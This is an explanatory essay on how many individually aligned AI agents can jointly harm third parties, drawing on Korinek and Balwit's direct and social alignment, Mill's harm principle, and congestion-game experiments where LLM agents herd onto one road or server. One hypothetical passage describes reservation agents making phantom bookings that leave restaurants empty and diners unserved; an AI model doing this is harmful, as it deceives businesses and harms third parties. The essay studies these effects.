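# Third-party and aggregate effects of many individually aligned AI agents

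## What it means for an AI agent to be aligned with one user

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks on a person's behalf. It reads web pages, fills in forms, sends messages and spends money, often over many steps and without asking for approval at each one. Much of the research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, is about whether such an agent does what the person in charge of it wants. But an agent can carry out its user's wishes without a mistake and still leave other people worse off, and many such agents together can create queues, paperwork and wasted effort that none of their users wanted.

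Ruth, an imaginary user in a mid-sized town, has an assistant that does four things for her in one day. In the morning it books a table for four on Saturday evening, having checked the restaurant's site every minute since the week's tables were released. It then disputes a parking fine. Ruth thinks a tree hid the sign, so the assistant looks up the council's rule on visible signs and submits her photographs with the challenge. In the afternoon it applies for forty jobs, with a separate letter for each. In the evening it posts a comment, which Ruth has read and agrees with, on a proposal for a block of flats across her road. Every statement it makes is true, and Ruth would do all four things herself if she had the time.

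Another party of four, who meant to ring the restaurant at lunchtime, finds that Saturday is fully booked. A council officer spends half an hour on the parking challenge, so the drivers behind Ruth in the queue wait that much longer for an answer. If she is right about the tree, though, the council may cut it back, which would help later drivers. Forty employers each have another letter to read, and several hundred applicants face one more competitor. The planning comment affects the developer, the official who must summarise it, and the people who would have moved into the flats. Those people do not yet know they have a stake, so they will not submit comments of their own.

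Ruth's assistant is an individually aligned agent, meaning an AI agent that does what its user wants, as the user would want it done, whatever the effect on others. An assistant that misread her request, or lied to the council when she would not have, would not be individually aligned. The other diners, the parking officer and the future tenants are third parties, people affected by an agent's action who are neither its user nor its provider (the company that supplies it). The officer's half hour is an externality, a loss or benefit from an act that falls on others and not on the person acting. The trimmed tree is also an externality, but a benefit rather than a loss.

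An equilibrium is a state in which no one can do better by changing only their own choice, and it can be bad for everyone in it. Suppose a hundred people in Ruth's town want the same kind of job, the job site lets each of them send at most a hundred applications, and each person's share of the interviews equals their share of all the applications sent. If everyone sends ten, everyone gets 1% of the interviews. If one person sends a hundred instead, their share rises to about 9%, so others do the same. Once everyone sends a hundred, each person's share is back to 1%, but employers have 10,000 applications to read instead of 1,000. No one has a reason to go back to ten alone, because their share would fall to about 0.1%.

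### Direct and social alignment

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes two things that people often conflate when they call an AI system aligned. A system is directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, whether or not it imposes externalities on others. It is socially aligned if it pursues goals consistent with the broader goals of society, counting the welfare of everyone it affects. The paper defines the operator as whoever creates, runs and controls the system. With a consumer assistant, those roles are split between the provider and the user, and an individually aligned agent is one that is directly aligned with the user.

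Aligning an AI system with even one user is hard. According to Korinek and Balwit, the user has to work out what she wants, convey it to the system, and have the system turn it into the right actions, and each step can go wrong. In one of their examples, a man going out for the evening tells his phone to "call Jon", meaning his brother, and it calls his boss at eleven at night. Better engineering could prevent this kind of mistake. But a system can complete all three steps perfectly without anyone having considered third parties, because none of the steps involves them.

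Korinek and Balwit give two versions of an example in which Mark builds a recommendation model to keep people engaged on a social network, and political polarisation rises as a result. In the first, Mark is dismayed, and they class the case as a failure of direct alignment because he specified his goal too narrowly. In the second, he finds out and carries on, and they class it as a failure of social alignment only. The model and its effect on the public are the same in both versions, so the classification depends only on whether Mark minds. Direct alignment therefore takes account of harm to others only as far as the operator cares about it.

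Most people care somewhat about others, so an agent that acts as Ruth would want will show some of her ordinary consideration for them. I doubt that this is enough when there are many agents. Korinek and Balwit allow that in theory it could be, because aligning an agent with a perfectly altruistic operator who knew what society preferred would also align it with society. (They add that an altruist who is wrong about what society prefers becomes a dictator.) But Ruth's challenge takes up only half an hour of one officer's time, and she has good grounds for it, so a considerate person would go ahead. Any trouble would come from ten thousand considerate people whose agents find good grounds in the same month, and her agent could not work that out from her values or anything she has told it.

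*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques et al., 2026) makes this second point, arguing that even an agent that follows its instructions and the values it was given exactly can do damage when the systems around it adjust to its behaviour. In a hypothetical example set on a Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027, three competing reservation systems learn to make phantom bookings to secure as many seats as possible for their users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and pricing algorithms adjust to the false demand. Fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables, and hundreds of people are unable to dine.

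This example is hypothetical, and nobody has measured anything like it. It also fits the definition above slightly awkwardly, since many users would refuse a phantom booking if asked. An agent that merely checks the site every minute is a clearer case. The same mechanism applies to both. In the standard model of a single agent learning by trial, the chance of moving from state *s* to state *s′* after action *a* is fixed, P(*s′* | *s*, *a*). Once restaurants, employers and other agents respond to what the agent does, that chance depends on the agent's own policy, the rule by which it picks its actions. Tests run before they respond therefore tell a developer little about how the agent will perform afterward. Trivedi and colleagues add that several equilibria are usually possible, some much better than others, and that capable agents choosing separately are not guaranteed to reach a good one.

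Building socially aligned agents is difficult partly because there is often no agreed target. Social alignment in Korinek and Balwit's sense means giving externalities their proper weight, not reducing them to zero, and this requires a ranking of outcomes that society accepts. They cite results by Condorcet and Kenneth Arrow showing that no general method, short of letting one person decide, turns many people's preferences into one complete and consistent ranking. That leaves a partial ranking, which covers matters on which nearly everyone agrees, such as the value of saving lives. Ruth's neighbours disagree about the flats, so an agent told to do what society wants about them would have no instruction it could follow. In some such cases, Korinek and Balwit note, people may at least agree to leave each other free to choose.

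They also separate two sources of social misalignment. Operators may break existing norms, or the norms may not cover some new externality that AI makes possible. Ruth's day is an example of the second. She broke no rule, and people have never much needed one about how many jobs a person may apply for in an afternoon, because the tedium of writing the letters kept the number down.

### How agents differ from people acting for themselves

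The most obvious change is that a request costs almost nothing to make. One reason to delegate a task, according to Korinek and Balwit, is that the agent's time has a lower opportunity cost, meaning that whatever else it could have been doing is worth less. A human secretary's time is cheaper than an executive's but still costs something. With an AI assistant, a thirty-ninth job application costs the user almost nothing more than the first thirty-eight. Providers do ration use. In a March poll of US adults for the research group Epoch AI (Ipsos, 2026), about a third of those who had used an AI service in the past week said that at least once or twice a month they had to wait before sending more messages. But these limits restrain the user's demands on the provider and don't depend on how busy the parking officer is.

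An agent also does not give up because it is tired or annoyed, as many people do when they complain, though it does stop when it hits an error or a usage limit. Ruth on her own would probably have let the fine go after one refusal. Her assistant will appeal as far as the rules allow unless she calls it off, and she has little reason to, since appealing takes no effort on her part. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, reports that they can now work autonomously for hours. Its usage data also show how little prompting this takes. The median conversation that produces a blog post in its chat and Cowork products has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session that produces one in Claude Code, its coding agent, has a single human prompt.

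Finally, many agents run on the same few models. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 44% of US adults report using ChatGPT and 24% Gemini. Ipsos asked only about the past week and found 31% for ChatGPT, 21% for Gemini and 11% for Microsoft Copilot, with no other service above 8%. If ten thousand people ask one model for a good restaurant for four on Saturday, they may well get much the same shortlist. This would be an instance of correlated choice, in which many agents choose alike because they share a model, an instruction or a piece of information. The evidence is indirect, since these surveys count people rather than the actions of agents, one service may run several models, and users give the same model different instructions. People who read the same guidebook have also always chosen alike, but few guidebooks were read by four in ten adults, and an agent can make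 the booking as well as suggest the restaurant.

### How far people delegate in 2026

All three differences apply fully only when the agent acts by itself. Someone who uses AI to draft letters, then reads and sends them, still spends a few minutes on each one and can still lose interest. So the figures for drafting help and for autonomous action need to be kept separate.

In the March poll by Ipsos, 59% of people who had used an AI service in the past week said they had at some point used one to write or edit text, but only 9% had ever used a system that completed tasks autonomously. That is 4% to 5% of all US adults, or somewhat more if some people outside the group had also tried one. The pattern is similar at work. In Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), a July survey of 1,106 employed US adults, 20% said that AI now handles at least one task that they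 or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. But AI rarely did most or all of a task. It did so for 10% of the workers who design software, and for less than 7% of the workers who do each of the other nine tasks in the survey.

Other surveys give higher estimates of autonomous use, mostly because their questions are broader. The consultancy EY (2026) surveyed more than 18,000 people in 23 markets and found that 16% had used AI that acts without human intervention in the previous six months. Its examples include self-driving taxis, so the more relevant figure for Ruth's errands is the 10% who had let an agent buy something for them. Rijo (2026), in *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them*, reports a Channel V Media survey of 7,675 people, which found that 8% of US adults use agentic AI and only 18% call agents a good idea. The questions differ too much to treat that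 8% as a doubling since March.

People's willingness to delegate is even harder to measure. Rijo's headline gives a figure of 40%, while ConsumerAffairs' *Survey shows most Americans would trust AI to shop for them* reports that 69% would let AI make a purchase without approving the individual transaction. A marketing agency commissioned the survey that produced the 69% figure. The same article shows how similar the two kinds of delegation are in practice. Amazon's assistant can buy an item automatically when its price falls to a level the customer has set, with 24 hours to cancel, while Target's shoppers confirm each purchase themselves.

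That confirmation may be a weak check. In Epoch AI's survey, workers used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with only minor edits, and a person who just glances at a letter before sending it is unlikely to catch much. AI use is also growing quickly. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports that the share of US adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. I think only a minority of users let agents act alone, far fewer than use AI for drafting, and that this is still too uncommon for most of the feared effects to have appeared.

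Whether anyone should restrain such agents depends on what people may do without permission. John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) gives the best-known answer, the harm principle, under which society may restrict a competent adult's conduct against their will only to prevent harm to others. Each of Ruth's errands harms any one stranger so little that most of us would call it her own business, and the same is true for the next ten thousand users. It is less clear whether the combined effect of all their requests can be everyone's business if each request is the user's own.

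## What Mill's harm principle says about acts that affect others

In *On Liberty*, the British philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill applies his harm principle to "the moral coercion of public opinion" as well as to legal penalties. If Ruth's neighbours shamed her out of contesting her parking fine, they would need the same justification as a council that refused to hear her. They could advise her against it, argue with her or plead with her. They could not force her to stop, or make her suffer for carrying on, unless her conduct harmed someone else. It would not be enough that she would be happier if she paid and forgot about it.

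Mill bases the harm principle on utility and gives up any help from "the idea of abstract right", such as a natural right to be left alone. He treats utility, by which he means the lasting interests of people capable of improvement, as the final test on every ethical question. He therefore cannot dismiss a large loss to the public just because many people each caused a small part of it. He has to explain why society should put up with the loss, or accept that it need not.

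### Self-regarding acts and the objection that no one is isolated

The principle leaves people free in whatever affects only themselves. Because almost every act also affects others, Mill counts an act as self-regarding if only the person acting is affected "directly, and in the first instance", or if any others affected take part with their "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent". When Ruth asks her assistant to explain a diagnosis or plan a week's meals, her act is clearly self-regarding, and so is that of two friends whose assistants agree a date for dinner.

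None of her four errands affects only herself and people who consented. The restaurant agreed to her booking, but the people who found Saturday full had not. Her comment on the flats is a special case because Mill protects the freedom to publish opinions almost as fully as freedom of thought, even though he admits that publishing concerns other people. He thinks this freedom matters nearly as much and rests largely on the same reasons.

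In chapter IV of *On Liberty* (1859), Mill responds to the objection that no one is entirely isolated, so people who seriously harm themselves also harm others. A man who squanders his property hurts those who depended on it and reduces the community's resources. If he ruins his health, he burdens his family and can no longer do what he owes to others. In either case, he may set a bad example. The objection extends to aggregate effects, since hardly any crime would do more to reduce the general good if such conduct "were very frequent".

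Mill concedes that the harm a person does to himself can also affect others, and asks which duty the person has broken. If drink or extravagance leads a man to violate "a distinct and assignable obligation", meaning a duty owed to particular people, his conduct is no longer self-regarding. A spendthrift who cannot pay his creditors or support his children may deserve punishment for failing them, but not for the spending. He would be equally at fault if he had prudently invested the money he owed them. Duties to the public work in the same way. Society should not punish a man simply for being drunk, but it should punish a policeman who is drunk on duty. "A definite damage, or a definite risk of damage" to an individual or to the public takes an act out of the province of liberty.

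The remaining case is what Mill calls constructive injury, where a person breaks no specific duty to the public and causes no perceptible hurt to any identifiable person except himself. Mill writes that society "can afford to bear" this inconvenience for the sake of freedom. This does not fully answer the point about frequency, because whether society can bear the inconvenience depends on how much of it there is, and Mill does not say what should happen if the amount grows.

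Mill's other reasons for restraint are more about who would be judging. He thinks the public is as likely to be wrong as right when it interferes with purely personal conduct, because it is deciding what is good for other people. He trusts majorities more on duties to others, where people only have to judge how a practice would affect themselves. This lends some support to letting a town decide how its parking appeals should work.

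Mill was also wary of people who claimed to be harmed by the combined effect of many people's acts. The secretary of an association that wanted to ban the sale of alcohol had argued that the trade invaded his "social rights", because it created disorder and he paid taxes to relieve the misery it caused. No single drinker raises anyone's taxes noticeably, so his argument was about drinkers as a group. Mill called the principle monstrous. He took it to mean that each of us has a right to have everyone else act exactly as they ought, and he thought such a right would justify any interference. A taxpayer in Ruth's town who objected to every parking appeal because appeals cost money would be making much the same claim.

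All these replies concern conduct that starts out as self-regarding, such as drinking or spending. For Mill, such conduct leaves the protected class when it violates an assignable obligation to someone else. An application or an appeal was never in that class, because someone else has to read it. Ruth's errands are therefore a proper subject for public discussion even if they involve no broken promise or unpaid debt.

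### Jurisdiction first, then general welfare

*On Liberty* argues that society has jurisdiction over conduct once it "affects prejudicially the interests of others". Whether interfering would promote the general welfare then "becomes open to discussion". Harm to others therefore makes it legitimate to consider interfering, but whether to interfere depends on the general welfare.

Brink (2007), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy*, distinguishes two views of how harm to others justifies regulation. Strong sufficiency holds that harm justifies regulation conclusively, while weak sufficiency holds that it gives a reason to regulate, which other reasons may outweigh. Brink thinks Mill rejects the first and accepts the second, and the text supports this reading. In chapter I, Mill says that a hurtful act creates a prima facie case for punishment,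 and in chapter V he warns that damage to others does not always justify interference, even though nothing else can. As Brink points out, this makes the "one very simple principle" less simple than Mill claimed, because it only establishes when society must not interfere, and some further principle has to settle what to do in the remaining cases.

Mill gives two reasons for leaving a harmful act alone. People may behave better when left to their own discretion than under any control society could exercise, or the control may do more harm than the act. When society holds back for these reasons, he wants people to judge themselves by their own conscience, and all the more strictly because no one else will judge them. This is a lot to ask of someone whose assistant sends the letters, since she may never see the queue they join.

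The second step also allows different responses. The law may punish acts that violate other people's rights. For acts that are hurtful or inconsiderate but violate no rights, *On Liberty* permits punishment only by public opinion. Mill also lets society enforce some positive duties, including giving evidence in court and doing a fair share of the work of defending the community. So the council in Ruth's town could consider limiting repeat appeals without intruding on her private life. It would still have to show that the limit did more good than harm, given that some appeals reveal problems such as a sign hidden by a tree.

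### Why losers in a competition have no complaint

Mill's main example of harm that society should leave alone is competition. In chapter V of *On Liberty*, he writes that whoever succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination gains from other people's loss, including their "wasted exertion and their disappointment". Mill accepts that these losses are real, but holds that mankind does better on the whole if people pursue their aims undeterred by them. He thinks the losers have no legal or moral right to protection from this sort of suffering, and that society should step in only when someone wins by fraud, treachery or force.

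Mill treats trade in a similar way. Selling to the public affects other people's interests, so trade is "a social act" and comes within society's jurisdiction. Governments once used that jurisdiction to fix prices and regulate manufacture. He thought these controls were wrong only because they did not work, and that buyers got cheaper and better goods when sellers were free and buyers could go elsewhere. He therefore says that free trade rests on different grounds from individual liberty, though equally solid ones. He accepts in principle that the state may control trade to prevent adulteration or to protect workers in dangerous jobs.

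Brink takes Mill's official position to be that the harm principle does not apply to economic losses from competition, and finds it hard to see why. A shopkeeper bankrupted by a cheaper rival is plainly worse off. Brink thinks it would be better to say that such losses are not harms in the relevant sense. One argument for this is that people in a fair market accept the risk of losing, so they consent to the loss. Another is that harm means damage to an interest a person has a right to, and a job applicant has a right to a fair chance at the job but not to the job itself.

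The argument from rights fits Mill's remark that disappointed competitors have no right to immunity. It fits the trade passage less well, because there he says that the seller's conduct is within society's jurisdiction and defends leaving it alone by its results. Even in the passage on examinations, he denies the losers a right because mankind gains by it. It seems more natural to read both passages as cases where society may consider interfering but should usually decide against it.

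For Ruth, the result is the same on either view. The party that wanted her table and the applicants who compete with her for forty jobs have lost fairly and have no complaint against her. But the exemption covers only competitors, and the employers who must read her letters and the official who must summarise her planning comment are not competing with her. Mill also remarks that conflicts of interest like these "often arise from bad social institutions", though he thinks some would be unavoidable under any institutions. A restaurant that gives tables to whoever checks its site most often has chosen an odd way to allocate them, and it could choose another.

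### Large families and the shorter working day

Later in the same chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill judges a form of competition much more harshly. He argues that in a country that is overpopulated or likely to become so, having more than a very small number of children is "a serious offence" against everyone who lives by wages, because the children will grow up to compete for work and lower pay. Mill says that the state may legitimately forbid people to marry unless they can show that they have the means to support a family, as some Continental states did.

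Mill has two grounds for this, one of which is concern for children born into wretchedness. The other, the offence against wage-earners, arises only from the combined effect of many families. No single family lowers a country's wages noticeably, yet Mill still calls the act an offence. He does not address how a single act can share the blame for a harm that only the total causes. He then applies his second step. Whether the marriage laws are wise depends on local circumstances and feelings, and where they are unwise, he would still have people condemn the conduct.

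The other passage, in *Principles of Political Economy*, is about working hours. Mill describes matters in which people need the law to carry out their own judgment, because they cannot act on it separately. He supposes that factory workers could go from ten hours a day to nine for the same pay, or nearly the same, and that they generally wanted to. He argues that they would still need a law, because each worker would gain by working ten hours while the others worked nine.

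Invented figures can illustrate his argument. Suppose everyone works ten hours for 60 pence. A worker who insists on nine hours while the rest work ten will lose either his job or a tenth of his pay, leaving him with 54 pence, so no one wants to go first. Now suppose they all move to nine hours together and still earn 60 pence. Anyone who then works a tenth hour earns about 67 pence, and the more faithfully the others keep to nine, the safer that extra pay is. Enough workers work the extra hour that the rest have to do the same to keep their jobs, and eventually they are all back at ten hours for 60 pence. This is the same kind of trap as the job applicants' move from ten applications each to a hundred.

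Mill hedges this argument more carefully than summaries usually suggest. He says he is not recommending such a law, and that whether wages would fall is a question of fact. He would prefer a change of custom that left anyone free to work longer hours, and he thinks this would do no harm if a large majority kept to nine, but he doubts that the majority would last. He makes the same argument about new colonies, where he thinks everyone would do better if settlers took no more land than they could farm, but no settler gains by holding back while his neighbours claim a thousand acres each. He even extends it to theft and fraud. Everyone wants a society without them, but no one has a reason to abstain alone when everyone else is free to rob him.

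Mill's argument about hours in the *Principles* also appears in *On Liberty*, in a passage on Sunday observance. Mill opposes Sunday laws based on religion, but he accepts that a weekly day of rest is a good custom and that workers cannot keep it without general agreement, since "some persons by working may impose the same necessity on others". If everyone worked on Sundays, they would end up doing seven days' work for six days' wages. Mill therefore thinks the law may suspend "the greater operations of industry" for a day. He thinks it should not restrict what people do with their own leisure or close places of amusement, whose few employees earn more for working on Sunday and are free to find another job.

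### Whether these passages fit the exemption for competition

At first sight, Mill's positions do not fit together. A man who works a tenth hour uses no fraud, treachery or force, and neither does a couple who have a sixth child. The loss to other workers from a larger labour force is what economists now call a pecuniary externality, an effect on others that works only through prices. A barrister in an overcrowded profession suffers the same kind of loss when more barristers qualify, and Mill tells him that he has no claim. Gray (1979), in *Mill*, contrasts a traditional view of Mill as incoherent with a revisionist view of him as consistent, and these pages seem to support the traditional view.

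Reading Mill in two steps removes most of the conflict. The barrister, the factory hand and the parents all affect other people's interests, so society may consider all three cases, and its answers differ because the balance of good and harm differs. Open competition for professions benefits the public enough to outweigh the losers' disappointment. Mill sees no such benefit in a further fall in wages where there are already too many workers, and in the case of the shorter day the workers themselves have concluded that their competition does them no good. On this reading, Mill's sentence about fraud and force gives his verdict on ordinary contests and does not limit what society may consider. The drawback is that the harm principle then protects less, because once an act affects other people at all, only society's estimate of the consequences protects the person acting.

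Those who define harm as the violation of a right can easily explain the barrister, but they have trouble with the large family. They would have to say that wage-earners have a right not to have their wages lowered by other people having children, which Mill never claims. They could reply that Mill bases rights on utility, so such a right might exist in an overpopulated country but not elsewhere. This would keep Mill consistent, but general welfare would then determine what counts as harm, which would bring the two readings fairly close together.

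Brink raises a related difficulty about public goods, such as defence and sanitation, which everyone can enjoy whether or not they have paid. If one person fails to contribute, the effect is tiny and falls on everybody, so it is hard to say that the person has breached an assignable obligation to anyone. Yet Mill thinks the state may compel people to contribute. Brink suggests that the harm principle might protect only basic liberties, such as those of conscience, expression, association, and tastes and pursuits. Society could then impose modest burdens on other conduct to secure important public benefits.

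This suggestion is attractive in Ruth's case. Hardly anyone would call checking a restaurant's website every minute a basic liberty, whereas making her planning comment plainly is one. But the suggestion does not explain what Mill says about families. Few choices are more central to someone's plan of life than whether to marry and have children, and Mill allows the state to restrict both. The difficulty about tiny contributions may also be smaller than Brink makes it. Mill introduces the idea of an assignable obligation to handle the cases of drunkards and spendthrifts, and he separately lists bearing one's share of common burdens among the things society may enforce. He also says that the public, and not only an individual, can suffer definite damage. The two-step reading fits more of the text than its rivals, even if Mill would not have liked how much it leaves to the second step.

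If it is right, Mill would let Ruth's town discuss a cap on job applications, and the obvious argument to use is the one about hours. The applicants cause the problem and are among those who suffer from it, and a cap might give each of them what they would choose if they could be sure that the others would comply. Whether they would choose it is a question of fact, as it was for the factory workers. Mill's tolerance for a minority who don't comply applies here only up to a point, because the number of interviews is fixed. If one of the hundred applicants in the earlier example sends a hundred applications instead of ten, the other ninety-nine fall from 1% of the interviews each to about 0.92%, which they might well accept. If ten of them do it, the other ninety fall to about 0.53% each, so a majority of nine in ten is no longer enough to secure the benefit.

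The future tenants of the flats are worse placed. They are not among the people whose assistants are submitting comments, so an agreement among the commenters would help them only if it also suited the commenters. A limit made for the tenants' sake would have to rest on the argument Mill used against large families, that many people's acts together injure others. It would also restrict the expression of opinion, which Mill was less willing to restrict than almost anything else.

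## Congestion: when many agents want the same thing at once

On Mill's view, the party that lost Saturday's table to Ruth has no complaint against her, because society does better when people are free to compete. That may not hold when many agents compete for something scarce. Congestion is a loss that each user of a limited resource imposes on the others by using it, as when one more car slows a busy road. It can arise in two ways. Every agent may make the best choice for its user, given what the others do, and the resulting equilibrium may still leave people worse off than another arrangement would. Or the best arrangement may itself be an equilibrium, so no user would gain by departing from it, but the agents miss it because they all choose alike.

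Economists study both with congestion games, models in which how good a choice is depends on how many others make it. Most of these games use roads because travel times are easy to add up, but a road can stand for a restaurant, a computer server or a charging point.

### Good choices that add up to a bad result

The economist Arthur Pigou described the simplest case in 1920. Suppose two roads lead from a suburb to a city. The wide road always takes 60 minutes. The narrow road takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers who use it, so 30 minutes if half use it and 60 if all do. While anyone is left on the wide road, the narrow one is quicker, so everyone moves to the narrow road and the trip takes 60 minutes. If the drivers split evenly, half would take 60 minutes and half 30, an average of 45. Nobody would be worse off than before, but the split would not last, because each driver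 on the wide road could save almost half an hour by switching.

Each driver on the narrow road adds 36 seconds to everyone's journey there. When the eightieth of the 100 drivers switches to it, her own journey falls from 60 minutes to 48. The 79 drivers already there lose 36 seconds each, about 47 minutes in total, and probably none of them notices.

The price of anarchy measures this loss. For traffic, it is the total travel time in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total that any arrangement could achieve, which for Pigou's roads is 60/45, or 4/3. The name comes from a 2001 paper by Papadimitriou, according to *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019). Roughgarden and Tardos proved that 4/3 is the maximum for any network in which each road's travel time is a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to its traffic, according to *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017). Real roads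 slow down more sharply as they fill. Under the standard Bureau of Public Roads formula, which uses the fourth power of traffic, the maximum is about 2.15, according to *Data-Driven Models of Selfish Routing* (2020).

Actual cities seem to do much better than the worst case. *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* reports that in Boston, London and New York the ratio is 1 when traffic is light, varies at intermediate levels, and returns to 1 as traffic grows further. Pigou's roads behave similarly. With half as many drivers, everyone takes the narrow road, which is also the best arrangement. With ten times as many, a tenth of them are enough to slow the narrow road to 60 minutes, so every trip takes 60 minutes, while the best possible average is 58.5. Self-interest lengthens the average trip most, relative to the best arrangement, when there is enough traffic to fill the good route but not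 enough to fill the others.

Estimates for Singapore depend on what researchers compare the recorded trips with. *How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (2017) compares students' recorded journeys with the best times in heavy traffic, for a ratio of 1.40, and with the best times in light traffic, for a ratio of 1.94. The higher figure compares a crowded road with a fairly empty one, which no rearrangement of the same drivers could produce. *When is selfish routing bad?* cites an upper estimate of only 1.11 to 1.22. If that is right, Singapore's drivers spend at most about a fifth more time on the road than they would under the best arrangement.

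Agents could push people closer to a bad equilibrium than they would get by themselves. Suppose 20 of Pigou's 100 drivers take the wide road out of habit and never check the alternative. The other 80 take the narrow road and need 48 minutes each, and the average over all 100 is 50.4. If the 20 then get assistants that compare the roads every morning, each assistant moves its user to the narrow road, which is quicker until all 100 drivers are on it and need 60 minutes each. The 20 save no time and the other 80 take 12 minutes longer, although every assistant did what its user wanted.

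### One warning and fifty copies of a model

The economist Brian Arthur described a problem in which difference of opinion helps. He liked to hear Irish music on Thursdays at El Farol, a bar with 60 seats, but only when it was not too crowded. Any forecast that all the regulars share will be wrong, because they will all come if they expect a quiet night and all stay home if they expect a crowd. Arthur simulated customers who each had a small set of different rules for predicting attendance from past weeks and used whichever rule had lately worked best. Average attendance settled at the number of seats. *Statistical Mechanics of Competitive Resource Allocation using Agent-based Models* (2013) concludes more generally that people need varied beliefs to use this kind of resource efficiently.

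AI agents that share a model may hold similar beliefs. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, tested this with two identical roads. Each road takes 20 + 80*n*/*N* minutes when *n* of the *N* commuters use it, so everyone travels for 60 minutes if they split evenly and 100 minutes if they all choose the same road. With 50 commuters, anyone who switches roads from an even split lengthens their own trip to 61.6 minutes, so the even split is an equilibrium. No other arrangement has a lower average travel time, and the price of anarchy for these roads is 1.

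The researchers had 50 agents choose a road in each of 60 daily rounds. Every agent was a separate call to the same small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 mini. The researchers gave each agent the rules and its own road and travel time from the previous five days, and instructed it to consider how others might react to the same information. They compared four versions of the daily broadcast, running each ten times.

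| What the agents read each morning | Typical average journey | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| No report | 96 minutes | Nearly all of them changed roads every morning |
| Yesterday's travel time on both roads | 71 minutes | About two-thirds changed roads each morning |
| A tip naming yesterday's less crowded road | 64 minutes | They stayed close to an even split |
| The same tip, with a warning that many drivers would follow it | 95 minutes | About 96% of them used the same road |

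An agent that read the one-sentence warning could reason that the others would move to the emptier road, so it should stay put. Because all the agents seem to have reasoned like this, hardly anyone moved, and the next morning's broadcast repeated the same tip and warning. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, the crowded road took 95.2 minutes. Any one of the 47 could have switched and arrived in 26.4 minutes, 69 minutes sooner. In an average round only 7% of agents changed roads, and all ten groups were still stuck after 100 rounds. In groups of 20 with the same broadcast, an agent that reached the empty road almost always went back to the crowded one the next day.

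An agent that lets its user lose an hour a day is not serving her well, so this is partly a failure of competence. But no simple fixed rule would have helped the group if every copy had followed it. In one run with no report, 29 agents were on the slower road and 21 on the faster. All 29 switched, which seems sensible, and the next split was 2 to 48. Neither staying nor switching works if every agent does it. To get near an even split, the agents have to differ from one another or choose partly at random. If each of the 50 agents had independently flipped a coin every morning, the average would have been 60.8 minutes, better than with any of the four broadcasts.

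The size of the effect depends a good deal on the model. The warning added only about 3 minutes with Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 5 with Gemini 3.5 Flash, and no group locked onto one road. Both models already tended to avoid the recommended road without the warning, so it had less to change. When GPT-5.4 mini reasoned before answering, its average under the warning fell from about 92 minutes to between 70 and 75. But the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, got stuck in all ten of its runs, including the five in which it read the tip with no warning, so better models may not solve the problem. The instruction to think about other drivers, which every agent received, may also have encouraged this second-guessing.

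### When people and agents share a road

Ezaki and colleagues also recruited 240 people to play in groups of 20, with a bonus for shorter journeys. Groups that saw the travel times averaged 62.0 minutes and groups that saw the tip and warning averaged 61.8, about what a group that size would get by flipping coins. Groups of 20 GPT agents took 73 and 96 minutes in the same two conditions. The people differed more from one another than the agents did, but they weren't noticeably cleverer about the game. Some took the recommended road nearly every time, others nearly always avoided it, and most kept to their habits. When shown the tip and warning, 98 of 100 agents followed the tip on fewer than a tenth of days, compared with 11 of 120 people.

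Another 240 people then played in mixed groups where everyone received the tip and warning. Participants knew that some players were AI, but not how many.

| Group of 20 | Average for everyone | Average for people | Average for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 agents, 15 people | 61.3 minutes | 61.3 minutes | 61.2 minutes |
| 10 agents, 10 people | 61.9 minutes | 57.2 minutes | 66.5 minutes |
| 15 agents, 5 people | 71.0 minutes | 43.5 minutes | 80.2 minutes |

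The people gradually moved to the road that the agents avoided. This kept the roads nearly even with five or ten agents, but it could not with 15, because 15 agents on one road make it take 80 minutes even if all five people use the other, which then takes 40. The results were close to those times. *Games with Rational and Herding Players* (2026) finds the same threshold in a theoretical two-road model. People who follow the crowd don't make the group worse off as long as they are no more than half of it, because the others spread out to compensate. Once followers are a majority, they can fill one road in equilibrium while everyone else takes the other.

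People do not seem to have needed to understand the agents. Their average guess of the AI share of their group was 63% when the true share was 25%, and 69% when it was 75%. They tended to leave a road after a slow day and stay after a fast one, which may be enough. The evidence on group composition is somewhat weaker than the averages suggest, because the researchers ran only eight groups of each kind and recruited some of them on the same nights.

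If each agent in these groups had been driving a real user to work, the users would have lost about 20 minutes a day compared with an even split, and the third parties would have gained 16. This failure is easier to correct than the one in Pigou's example, because a user whose assistant takes the slow road every morning has a reason to complain or change assistants, which gives the provider a reason to fix it. Nobody on Pigou's narrow road has grounds to complain to a provider, since no assistant could have found its user a quicker way to work.

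### The same information or different information

One possible remedy is to tell agents more about the available capacity. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested this with two simulated servers. Each agent had one job to finish before a deadline. Server A had recovered from a failure, but the delayed status report still gave its capacity as zero. With one round left, nine agents still had unfinished jobs. Server A could complete six jobs and server B two, so the group could have finished eight. All nine agents saw a true record of a job that A had just completed.

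The agents treated the record as accurate, and most of them then chose A. GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent nearly all their requests there, finished about six jobs and left B idle. An agent that joined eight others at A had a two-in-three chance of success, but it would have been certain to succeed at B. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favoured B, the smaller server, and finished only 4.88 jobs on average. In a separate test, the researchers told Haiku and Luna how many agents were competing. Haiku still chose A every time, and Luna's choices shifted in opposite directions depending on the layout of the status report.

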